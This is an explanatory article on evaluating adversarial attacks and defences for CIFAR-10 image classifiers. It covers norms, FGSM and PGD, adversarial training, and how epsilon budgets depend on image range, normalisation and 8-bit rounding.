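# Evaluating adversarial attacks and defences on CIFAR-10: epsilon scales, accuracy curves and the limits of visual inspection

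## Background: CIFAR-10, adversarial examples and how attacks are run

An adversarial attack deliberately makes a small change to an image so that an image classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the altered images adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network and image they tried, they could produce a near-copy of the image that the network misclassified. Researchers have since proposed many defences, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers quickly show most defence papers to be incorrect, and they put much of the blame on poor testing. Much of the testing of defences uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and nearly all of it depends on epsilon (ε), the largest change the attacker may make.

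### The images

CIFAR-10 dates from 2009. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, researchers at the University of Toronto built it to evaluate generative models (programs that produce images), taking a subset of the older Tiny Images collection and giving it more reliable labels. It later became a benchmark for classifiers.

*The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes 60,000 colour images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 images and the test set has 10,000, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. Each test image therefore accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, and random guessing scores about 10%. The classes do not overlap, and pickup trucks, which could count as automobiles or trucks, are left out.

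Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The files store each number in one byte, as a whole-number level from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum). The classifier receives only this list of numbers, and an attack changes the numbers in it. The worked examples below use levels from 0 to 255. Many programs first divide every level by 255, so papers usually write a limit of 8 levels as 8/255.

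### Classifier, loss and gradient

A CIFAR-10 classifier is, in practice, a neural network that takes the 3,072 numbers and outputs ten, one for each class. The last stage makes the ten outputs positive and makes them add up to one, so people can read them as probabilities. The class with the largest output is the network's answer.

The loss measures how badly the network did on one image. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. Training adjusts the network's internal parameters, called weights, to reduce the loss on the training images.

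An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase the loss. This requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, a list of 3,072 slopes that each measure how fast the loss changes as one colour value increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of them in one backward pass through the network.

Suppose an image x has correct class y. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example within ε if the size of the perturbation, x′ − x, is at most ε and the classifier assigns x′ a class other than y. Carlini and colleagues point out that this definition assumes such a small change leaves the true class the same. Otherwise, the classifier has made no mistake.

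### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

A threat model states the conditions under which a defence is supposed to hold. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They insist on one for practical reasons, but equally because no experiment can contradict a defence that has no stated conditions.

An attack is untargeted if it aims for any wrong answer and targeted if it aims for a particular one. Most people use untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) explains that the choice matters more on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, where an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another, whereas the ten CIFAR-10 classes are so distinct that any error is a meaningful one. In theory an untargeted attack is easier, but Carlini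 and colleagues note that targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn sometimes succeeds where a single untargeted run fails, because raising a wrong class's score and lowering the right class's score are slightly different searches.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker has no such access. Some black-box attackers can submit images and see the class probabilities, or only the predicted class. Others build adversarial examples on a substitute network, and these often fool the target model too. Researchers normally test defences against white-box attacks, following the old security principle that a defender cannot count on keeping the method secret. These tests also cover weaker attackers, since a defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge should survive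 one with less.

Capability, for the attacks discussed here, comes down to ε and the norm that measures it.

### Four norms, one perturbation

A norm is a rule for turning a whole perturbation into a single size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a perturbation v with n entries:

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

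Setting p = 2 gives ordinary Euclidean length, and p = 1 gives the sum of the absolute changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single absolute change, which is the limit of the formula as p grows. The ℓ0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts the entries that changed.

Suppose an image had only four values, 120, 64, 200 and 250, and an attack turned them into 123, 60, 200 and 238. The perturbation is (+3, −4, 0, −12).

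| Norm | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest of 3, 4, 0, 12 | 12 |
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16 + 0 + 144) = √169 | 13 |
| ℓ1 | 3 + 4 + 0 + 12 | 19 |
| ℓ0 | entries that changed | 3 |

An ℓ∞ limit of 8 excludes this perturbation because it contains one change of 12. The same limit allows (+8, −8, +8, −8), which is larger by the other three measures (16 in ℓ2, 32 in ℓ1 and 4 in ℓ0). An ε value therefore gives little information unless its norm is stated.

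The ℓ0 norm can count either changed entries or changed pixels. A perturbation that alters two colour values in one pixel and one in the next changes three entries but only two pixels. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, because they think an attacker who can alter one colour of a pixel but not the others makes little sense. Here, ℓ0 counts entries.

### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack in common use takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it from an explanation of why adversarial examples exist. Suppose a classifier's score for a class is a weighted sum of n inputs, and an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The attacker moves the score furthest by changing every input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The small effects then add up, and the score moves by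 ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight.

For CIFAR-10, with n = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, that product is about 96 × m. Random noise that moves each value up or down by ε changes every value as much as the attack does, but its effects on the score mostly cancel. If all the weights have size m, the noise shifts the score by roughly 1.7 × m.

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves enough like one over short distances, with the gradient standing in for the weights. Hence the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

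x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

For the same four values, 120, 64, 200 and 250, with ε = 8 and a gradient of (0.02, −0.5, 0.0001, 0.03), the attack uses only the gradient's signs, which are +, −, +, +. The step gives 128, 56, 208 and 258, and the attack clips 258 to 255, the highest legal level. The third value moves by the full 8 even though its slope is almost zero, because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, and moving one less would not let another move more. In *Adversarial Example Generation* (2018), Inkawhich's tutorial for the PyTorch programming library, the core of the attack is three lines of code that take the sign, add the step and clip.

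FGSM needs little computation because it calculates the gradient only once, at the original image, and then moves the full distance in a single step. If the loss curves along the way, that step may end at an image the model still classifies correctly. Carlini and colleagues say that FGSM's inventors meant it to demonstrate linearity, not to be a strong test, and they advise against any evaluation that uses it alone.

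### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) covers the same distance in smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. The name comes from optimisation, where the goal is usually to minimise a function. The attack increases the loss by minimising its negative. In its ℓ∞ form, PGD works as follows.

1. Start from the original image plus a random perturbation within ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
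3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Bring back any value that has gone further than ε from the original. This is the projection.
5. Clip every value to the image range, here 0 to 255.
6. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times.

With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel value of 64 may range from 56 to 72. If the random start puts it at 69 and the slope is positive for the first two steps, the value goes to 71, then to 73, and the projection returns it to 72. By then the other 3,071 values have moved too, so the slope for this one may have changed sign, in which case the next step takes it down to 70. FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot make that correction. For a pixel value of 250, the upper limit is 255 rather than 258, because pixel values cannot exceed 255.

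Kurakin and colleagues described the forerunner of this attack, which starts from the original image itself. They combined the projection and the clipping in one formula, min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, x′)), where x is the original value and x′ is the proposed one. They moved each value by one level per step. Under their rule for the number of steps, the attack takes ten steps at ε = 8, two more than needed to reach the edge of the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used random starts and made PGD the standard. PGD is a fixed-budget attack, which looks for a misclassified image within a given ε, while minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

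Mądry and colleagues' tests on one defended CIFAR-10 network, all at ε = 8 in ℓ∞, clearly show the benefit of the extra steps.

| Attack | Network that supplied the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the defended network | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the defended network | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the defended network | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
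| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained on ordinary images | 86.0% |

Every row tests the same network. Its accuracy is 10.3 points lower under 20-step PGD than under FGSM, so an evaluation using only FGSM would count 1,030 more test images as robust. Accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on true robustness, since a better attack could lower it. The last two rows are black-box attacks. PGD has almost no effect when it uses gradients from an undefended copy of the network, and the resulting 86.0% accuracy reflects the attacker's limited knowledge more than the network's robustness.

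The random start has two uses. First, it moves the attack away from the original image, where the gradient can be misleading, especially if training has flattened or twisted the loss there. Such distortion is a form of gradient masking, in which a defence makes its gradients useless to attacks without removing the adversarial examples. Second, it lets an attacker run PGD from several starting points and keep any success, which helps because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues reduced one network's accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% by going from one start to 20, with 40 steps each.

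They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images. The peaks it found were far apart but nearly equal in height, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is reasonable for the networks they examined, but it doesn't extend to a defence that spoils the gradients, because PGD then climbs in the wrong direction from every start.

### Adversarial training

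The defended network in the table was produced by adversarial training, the method behind most of the strongest defences. At each training step, an attack alters the images and the weights are adjusted to lower the loss on the altered versions. Mądry and colleagues define the goal as finding the weights that minimise the average, over all images, of the largest loss an attacker can cause within ε. PGD approximates this largest loss. Goodfellow and colleagues had already made a version of adversarial training practical with FGSM, which cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST. However, Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets a network trained on FGSM examples learns to handle those examples but has no resistance to PGD. For CIFAR-10 they used seven PGD steps of 2 levels each at ε = 8. Recent recipes differ little, and *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial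 Robustness* (2026) uses ten steps, each a quarter of ε. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images (87.3% in the table, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training) and requires much more computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that with a ten-step attack each training iteration takes nine times as much computation.

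### Why such a small dataset

Researchers still work with 32×32-pixel images mainly because attacks take so much computation. Running twenty-step PGD on the CIFAR-10 test set takes 200,000 gradient computations, or four million with twenty restarts. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) evaluates defences on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100, but uses only a subset of ImageNet, citing the computation needed to generate adversarial examples as a reason. Training on small images can also take a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

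Adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 remains unsolved. Bartoldson and colleagues call CIFAR-10 a "toy" dataset, and the best classifiers label almost all clean images correctly, but their compute-intensive network kept only 74% accuracy under attack at 8/255.

Researchers also use CIFAR-10 partly out of habit, which has some merit because they can compare a new defence with years of earlier results, many of them on the public leaderboard RobustBench. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, tests its defence on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, with PGD at 20 and 100 steps, and with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, all at the perturbation budget that Mądry and colleagues chose in 2017. Researchers exploring alternatives to adversarial training use the dataset too. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues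 (2026) test the robustness of a network built from coupled oscillators on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

*Robust Alignment* (2026) runs one of its main comparisons on CIFAR-100, partly because it better matches larger practical tasks and partly because of a published concern that CIFAR-10 may not be representative enough for the usual way of training networks. Its other large comparison reports results on both datasets.

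## The same epsilon on different image ranges

An ε can't be interpreted without knowing the range of the image values. When values run from 0 to 255, an ε of 8 lets an attacker change each value by up to about 3% of the range. The same ε imposes no limit on images scaled from 0 to 1, because no value can change by more than 1.

A program moves an image from one range to another by multiplying every value by a constant a and adding a constant b. The constant b cancels out of the perturbation:

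(a·x′ + b) − (a·x + b) = a·(x′ − x)

Multiplying pixel values by a factor a multiplies the ℓ∞ budget ε by |a|. Converting images from [0, 255] to [0, 1] therefore divides ε by 255. Converting from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] doubles ε because the new range is twice as wide.

*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) lists three conversions that ImageNet classifiers use. If i is the stored level, they are i/255 − 0.5, 2i/255 − 1, and i minus a mean taken over the training images. A budget of 8 levels becomes 8/255 under the first and 16/255 under the second, and it stays 8 under the third, which only shifts the values. Two copies of Inception-v3 use the first and second conversions respectively, so readers can't infer a model's range from its name.

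### One budget in four forms

Many CIFAR-10 programs divide pixel values by 255, then subtract each colour channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation. This centres the inputs on zero with a spread of about one, which makes training easier. The table converts the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 levels into each form, where p is the stored level.

| Image range | Conversion | ε for 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
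| 0 to 255 | p | 8 |
| 0 to 1 | p/255 | 8/255 ≈ 0.0314 |
| −1 to 1 | 2p/255 − 1 | 16/255 ≈ 0.0627 |
| Normalised, red | (p/255 − 0.491)/0.247 | 0.127 |
| Normalised, green | (p/255 − 0.482)/0.2435 | 0.129 |
| Normalised, blue | (p/255 − 0.447)/0.2616 | 0.120 |

Suppose an attack raises a red value from 64 to 72, the most this budget allows. On the 0–1 range, the value goes from 0.251 to 0.282. On the −1 to 1 range, it goes from −0.498 to −0.435, and after normalisation, from −0.972 to −0.845. The increases of 0.0314, 0.0627 and 0.127 all represent the same change of 8 levels.

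*Homework 10*, a 2021 course notebook from National Taiwan University, derives the last conversion for students who attack CIFAR-10 classifiers. Subtracting one normalised pixel value from another cancels the mean and leaves the difference in levels divided by 255 times the standard deviation, so a budget of 8 levels becomes 8/(255 × std). The notebook's standard deviations, 0.202, 0.199 and 0.201, differ from those in the table, although both sets are described as statistics of CIFAR-10.

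Both sets are in common use. The larger values measure the spread of all the red, green or blue values in the training set. The values near 0.20 come from computing a standard deviation within each image and averaging the results, which leaves out differences in brightness between images. A network can learn with either set, but the attack has to use the same set as the network. With the smaller set, 8 levels become about 0.155, 0.158 and 0.156. If an evaluator converts ε with the smaller set while the network normalises with the larger one, the attacker gets 9.8 levels in red and green and 10.4 in blue. The reverse mistake gives the attacker only about 6.5 levels in red and green and 6.1 in blue.

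### The right number on the wrong range

Forgetting the conversion altogether causes larger errors. The table shows some common combinations, assuming the larger standard deviations.

| ε entered | Range the attack works on | Real budget in levels | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | −1 to 1 | 4 | too high |
| 8/255 | normalised | 1.98 red, 1.95 green, 2.09 blue | much too high |
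| 8/255 | 0 to 255 | 0.03 | almost the clean accuracy |
| 0.127 | 0 to 1 | 32 | much too low |
| 8 | 0 to 1 | unlimited | near zero |

The first two errors are the most dangerous because they make the defence look stronger than it is, yet the results are believable. Accuracy still falls as ε grows, but more slowly than it would if ε were scaled correctly.

Setting epsilon on the wrong scale can greatly inflate a defence's measured accuracy. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack and ran it on dozens of published defences. One of these, a CIFAR-10 classifier called JEM-10, kept 48.0% accuracy at 4/255 and 9.9% at 8/255. An evaluator who entered 8/255 for inputs between −1 and 1 would have reported about 48% accuracy instead of 9.9%, because 8/255 on that range is equivalent to 4/255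 on inputs between 0 and 1.

The normalisation error can make a defenceless network look partly robust. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of shrinking a training set to a few synthetic images per class. Under PGD attack, CIFAR-10 networks trained on 50 images per class produced by a method called D⁴M averaged 23.08% accuracy at 2/255, 3.84% at 4/255 and 0.06% at 8/255. An evaluator who enters 8/255 on normalised inputs is attacking at about 2/255, and so would report about 23% accuracy for these networks when their accuracy at 8/255 is almost zero.

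Entering 8 for inputs between 0 and 1 causes the opposite problem, a budget that is far too large. It equals 2,040 levels on the 0–255 scale, so PGD's projection step never limits the perturbation and only clipping keeps the values in range. FGSM then sends every value with a nonzero gradient to 0 or 1, leaving a grid of pure colours such as red, cyan and white. If PGD starts from uniform random noise within ±8, clipping sends about 15 out of 16 values to an extreme before the first step. An attacker with this budget could replace a frog with a photograph of a truck, so the near-zero accuracy does not measure the defence's robustness.

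Less extreme versions of this error are easy to make. In a 2018 mailing-list thread, *are eps values hard coded?*, a user of the attack library CleverHans had attacked CIFAR-10 and MNIST images at ε from 0.1 to 0.8 and was surprised that even 0.2 badly degraded them. Ian Goodfellow, the first author of the FGSM paper, answered that 0.2 is "really big" and that the first thing to check was whether the data was scaled from 0 to 1, from −1 to 1, or in standard deviations. The user's pixels were between 0 and 1, so an ε of 0.2 was equivalent to 51 levels on the 0–255 scale, and 0.8 to 204.

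Two other settings also depend on the range, and one is the step size. If an evaluator converts ε correctly to 0.127 for the red channel but leaves the PGD step at 2/255, each step moves a red value by only half a level. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps in training. Starting from the original image, seven steps of this size cover at most 3.5 of the 8 levels that ε allows.

The clipping range can also be wrong. After normalisation, valid red values run from about −1.99 (no red) to 2.06 (full red). A program that clips normalised values to 0–1 raises every below-average red value to the average, so a red level of 64 becomes 125. It also lowers every red level above 188 to 188. The classifier then receives a washed-out picture, and the resulting errors count as successes for the attack.

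### Decimal values of epsilon

Even on the correct range, different ways of writing ε allow slightly different budgets. Some papers give levels, as *Defensive Quantization* (2019) does when it reports an FGSM attack at ε = 8. Others give a fraction of 255 or a rounded decimal. Li and colleagues use two forms in one paper: 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 in most tables, and plain 1, 2, 3 and 4 for AutoAttack, with a note that the unit is 1/255. Those forms are exact. Decimals usually aren't:

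| ε on the 0–1 range | Levels |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7.65 |
| 0.031 | 7.905 |
| 8/255 | 8 |
| 0.0314 | 8.007 |

Croce and Hein treated 8/255 and 0.031 as different values, listing 25 CIFAR-10 defences under the first and three under the second in their main results. One of the three, a widely used form of adversarial training called TRADES, had 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% robust accuracy at 0.031. If its accuracy fell evenly as epsilon rose from 0 to 0.031, it lost about 4 percentage points per pixel level. At that rate, raising epsilon to 8/255, about a tenth of a level higher, would lower its accuracy by another 0.4 points.

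That estimate is rough and the difference is small, but it could change the ranking. The two defences nearest to TRADES in the 8/255 list scored 53.42% and 52.84%. TRADES would rank between them at 53.08%, but below both if it scored 0.4 points less. By the same estimate, testing at 0.03 would overstate its accuracy by about 1.4 points.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, still rounds its values, giving the default budget as "0.031 (8/255)" and the PGD step as "0.007 (2/255)". A step of 0.007 is 1.79 levels, about 11% short of 2. This makes little difference over Talluri's 100 steps, which can still cross the whole budget many times. The framework also tests a list of ℓ∞ budgets in which the closest to 8/255 is 0.03, or 7.65 levels. Writing fractions such as 8/255 in the code as well as in the paper avoids these rounding errors.

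### Saving attacked images in 8 bits

Image files normally store whole levels, while attacks calculate with fractions. If an attack moves a value from 64 to 64.3, rounding returns it to 64 when the image is saved, while 64.6 becomes 65. Rounding to the nearest level erases changes smaller than half a level and alters larger ones by up to half a level. Some programs truncate the value instead, dropping the fraction, so 71.9 becomes 71. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, report that papers converting their images to whole levels at the end usually truncate. Truncation can also darken a value the attack never changed. If arithmetic error turns 64 into 63.9999, it is saved as 63.

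Bu and colleagues ran 20 publicly available attack and verification tools with default settings and counted successes before and after converting the images to whole-number pixel levels. Fourteen of the 20 had fewer successes after the conversion. The following results come from 100 ImageNet images.

| Attack | How it works | Success before conversion | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, the forerunner of PGD | fixed budget, whole-level steps | 100% | 100% |
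| L-BFGS | minimum norm | 100% | 77% |
| NES-PGD | fixed budget, estimated gradients | 100% | 53% |
| DeepFool | minimum norm | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | minimum norm | 100% | 10% |

The results are best compared within each row, because the tools attacked different networks and some aimed for a particular wrong class while others accepted any. Bu and colleagues also found several requests for help on GitHub from people whose adversarial examples stopped working after they saved them.

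Rounding pixel values to whole levels affects minimum-norm attacks most because their images lie just beyond the boundary between two classes, where a small error can push them back. The changes are also tiny. One of Zhang and colleagues' attacks on Inception-v3 had an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.28 on the 0–1 range. Spread evenly over the 268,203 values of a 299 × 299 colour image, that would be 0.14 levels per value, and rounding would erase it all. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by rounding during the attack.

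CIFAR-10 images have far fewer values, so each value has to change more. The smallest average perturbation Zhang and colleagues measured on an undefended CIFAR-10 network was 0.21, which is close to one level per value if spread evenly. Rounding still affects perturbations of that size, but it doesn't protect the classifier. DDN, which achieved this figure, rounds the image after every step so that later steps can correct the rounding errors. It fooled the network on every image the network had originally classified correctly.

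On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues ran their own 20-step attack with rounding either once at the end or after each step. Both versions succeeded on every image, but the average perturbation was 1.44 with rounding at the end and 0.41 with rounding after each step.

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner observed that rounding rarely affects FGSM at ε = 0.1 (25.5 levels) but matters for the much smaller changes their own attacks make. They rounded every image before counting it as a success. For cases where rounding weakens the attack, they described a search over neighbouring whole-level images. The 10% in the table is therefore what a user gets by running the tool with its default settings and then simply rounding, and a more careful attacker would do better.

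Rounding should have little effect on a fixed-budget attack at 8/255. PGD pushes many values to the edge of the budget, exactly 8 levels from the original, and rounding leaves these unchanged. The remaining values move by at most half a level. A budget that isn't a whole number of levels can slightly reduce the attack's success. On MNIST, Bu and colleagues ran FGSM at ε = 0.3, which is 76.5 levels, and success fell from 98.61% to 98.58% after conversion. At 76/255 there was no loss.

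With ε = 0.031, a pixel value changed by the full budget moves 7.905 levels, which rounds to 8 and slightly exceeds the limit. An evaluator who enforces 0.031 strictly on saved files can therefore allow changes of at most 7 levels. When ε is below 1/255, no altered 8-bit image fits within the budget, so any fall in accuracy comes from inputs that an ordinary image file cannot store.

Whether to allow fractional pixel levels depends on the attacker. Someone who uploads an image file has to use whole levels, but someone who can feed numbers directly into the network doesn't. Croce and Hein allow fractions, since they define images as real numbers between 0 and 1. This is a stricter test of the defence because the attacker can use every 8-bit image within ε as well as the fractional ones. The distinction matters most for minimum-norm results, which should be reported with a note on whether the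 distances were measured before or after rounding.

### Other norms

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets rescale by the same factor as the ℓ∞ budget, because multiplying every change by a constant multiplies all three norms by that constant. Croce and Hein test CIFAR-10 defences at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on the 0–1 range, which is 127.5 on 0–255 and 1.0 on −1 to 1. The 127.5 is the length of the whole perturbation, so it cannot be compared directly with an ℓ∞ limit of 8, which applies to each value separately. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, an ℓ2 perturbation of that length changes each value by 2.3 levels.

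Normalisation complicates ℓ2 because the three channels have different standard deviations. On the 0–1 range, the perturbations no longer than 0.5 form a ball. Dividing by the standard deviations stretches this ball by a different amount in each channel, to a radius of 2.02 in the red directions, 2.05 in green and 1.91 in blue. The result is an ellipsoid. If r, g and b are the lengths of the red, green and blue parts of the normalised perturbation, the original limit becomes:

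(0.247 r)² + (0.2435 g)² + (0.2616 b)² ≤ 0.5²

No single ε for normalised inputs reproduces this limit. A ball of radius 2.02 would allow a purely blue perturbation with a true length of 0.53 but would stop a purely green one at 0.49. Standard ℓ2 PGD also brings an image back within the budget by multiplying the whole perturbation by one factor, which gives the nearest allowed point only for a ball. Finding the nearest point on an ellipsoid requires solving an equation numerically. The problem is milder in ℓ∞ because each value has its own limit, so it is enough to set a separate budget for each channel, as *Homework 10* does.

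Forgetting the conversion causes a much larger error than ignoring the small differences between channels. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on normalised inputs has a true length between 0.12 and 0.13, about a quarter of what the evaluator intended.

Rescaling does not change the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many values were changed, but numerical error and rounding can. Converting an image to another range and back may leave differences of a millionth of a level, which a program will count as changes if it checks only for exact equality. Saving in 8 bits erases changes smaller than half a level. Rounding to whole levels before counting removes the conversion errors and gives the number of changes that remain in the saved image.

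### Attacking in 0–1 space and measuring the result

The safest approach is to keep images between 0 and 1 throughout the attack and make normalisation the first layer of the model. The model then takes an unnormalised image and returns class scores, and backpropagation through the normalisation layer gives the gradient with respect to that image. The evaluator can set ε to 8/255 and the step size to 2/255, clip images to 0–1, and use the same settings for networks with different normalisation constants.

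Inkawhich's PyTorch tutorial, which attacks an MNIST classifier, does nearly the same thing by hand. It computes the gradient with respect to the normalised image, restores the image to the 0–1 range, takes the FGSM step, clips the result to that range and normalises it again for the classifier. Using the normalised image's gradient works because FGSM needs only the gradient's signs, and dividing by a positive standard deviation doesn't change them. An ℓ2 attack on colour images uses the gradient's direction, which changes if the channels have different standard deviations, so it needs the gradient with respect to the 0–1 image.

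In the tutorial, the classifier's accuracy at ε = 0.3 is 16.5%. Without the conversion, the attack would have applied 0.3 directly to normalised inputs. Because the standard deviation for MNIST is 0.3081, this would have been a perturbation of about 0.092 on the original pixel scale. Accuracy would then have been around 91%, judging by the tutorial's figures for 0.05 and 0.1.

AutoAttack works on images with pixel values between 0 and 1, so a model trained on normalised inputs needs an extra layer to normalise them. Foolbox takes the range as "bounds" and the mean and standard deviation as "preprocessing". In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, these arguments are "clip_values" and "preprocessing". In both libraries, ε is measured on the images before preprocessing. If the data loader has already normalised the images, supplying the mean and standard deviation normalises them twice. Clean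 accuracy is a useful first check, because a model that scores well below its usual figure on unattacked images is probably receiving images in the wrong range.

Correct settings do not guarantee a correct perturbation, so the evaluator should also measure the images that the attack produces. In *Homework 10*, for example, the FGSM function doesn't clip, and the program records accuracy on the unclipped, unrounded images. It clips and rounds them only when preparing to save them, so the printed accuracy may differ from the accuracy on the saved images.

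A measurement of the final images needs only a few steps:

1. Take the exact images that produced the reported accuracy. If the attacker is supposed to submit files, save the images, load them again and classify the loaded copies.
2. Convert the originals and the attacked images to the 0–255 range, and store both as signed or decimal numbers. In unsigned 8-bit arithmetic, 56 − 64 gives 248 instead of −8.
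3. Subtract the originals and find the largest absolute change in each channel, for each image and for the whole test set. For an ℓ2 attack, compute the length of the perturbation as well.
4. Check that the attacked values lie between 0 and 255.

At 8/255, the largest change should be 8 levels, apart from a tiny arithmetic error. PGD should reach this limit in nearly every image, because its sign steps push values towards it. A maximum of 4 suggests that the inputs ran from −1 to 1. Maxima of 1.98, 1.95 and 2.09 in red, green and blue suggest inputs normalised with the larger standard deviations, and about 1.6 in all three suggests the smaller ones. These differences are visible only before rounding, because a saved file would show 2 levels in every case. A maximum of 3.5 after seven steps from the original image suggests that someone converted ε but not the step size.

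The same measurement shows when an attack's steps add up to more than the limit. It takes one subtraction per image and no gradients, so there is little reason to leave it out. If a paper reports the largest measured change beside ε, readers can also check that the attack stayed within the limit without running the code.

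## What an epsilon value allows: norms, image size and customary budgets

The image range, the norm and the image size all affect what an ε value allows. Most papers use one of a few customary budgets, given here on the 0–1 range.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 3.0 | no settled value |
| MNIST | 0.3 | no settled value | no settled value |

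ℓ1 budgets vary the most. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, use 2, 4 and 12 on CIFAR-10 and 10, 20 and 255 on ImageNet, depending on the network.

Certified defences, which come with a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes the network's answer, have their own customary values. The radius is usually measured in ℓ2. For networks whose outputs can change only at a limited rate, CIFAR-10 papers usually report accuracy at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 allows a change of only 0.65 levels per value if the attacker changes all 3,072 values equally, whereas an ℓ∞ limit of 36/255 would allow 36 levels. Another method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Its guarantee holds with high probability, and papers usually report accuracy at radii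 of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0.

### Where 8/255 came from

Early papers used different budgets. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1 in 2014, but on preprocessed images, so their figure doesn't convert directly to levels. Kurakin and colleagues limited most of their ImageNet experiments to 16 levels or fewer, because people would notice only slight noise, if any.

Mądry and colleagues then chose 8 levels for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. They wanted the allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, and they adopted the ℓ∞ limit from earlier work as a natural way to do this. They also called for better measures of similarity. But they give no reason in the main text for choosing 8 over 6 or 12, for example. Later researchers used the same value largely to keep results comparable, which doesn't show that the budget is right.

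The MNIST budget is far larger, at 76.5 levels. MNIST digits are mostly pure black and white, so the stroke stays visible under a grey haze. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read a digit under noise of this size.

### Converting between norms

For a perturbation v with n values, the sizes in the three main norms limit one another:

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖v‖∞

‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖v‖₂

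The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes of a perturbation are equal when only one value changes and furthest apart when every value changes by the same amount. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an attack that moves each of them by 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 and an ℓ1 size of 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96.4. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) gives the same ℓ2 limit as 443/255, and gives an ℓ2 limit of 8.4 for MNIST, where the ℓ∞ limit is 0.3.

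An attacker can distribute an ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget across an image in very different ways. The table shows the extremes for the three CIFAR-10 budgets, ignoring clipping.

| Budget | Change if all values move equally | Change if only one value moves | Values that can move by 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8 levels | 8 levels | 3,072 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 2.3 levels | 127.5 levels | 254 |
| ℓ1, 12 | 1.0 level | 255 levels | 382 |

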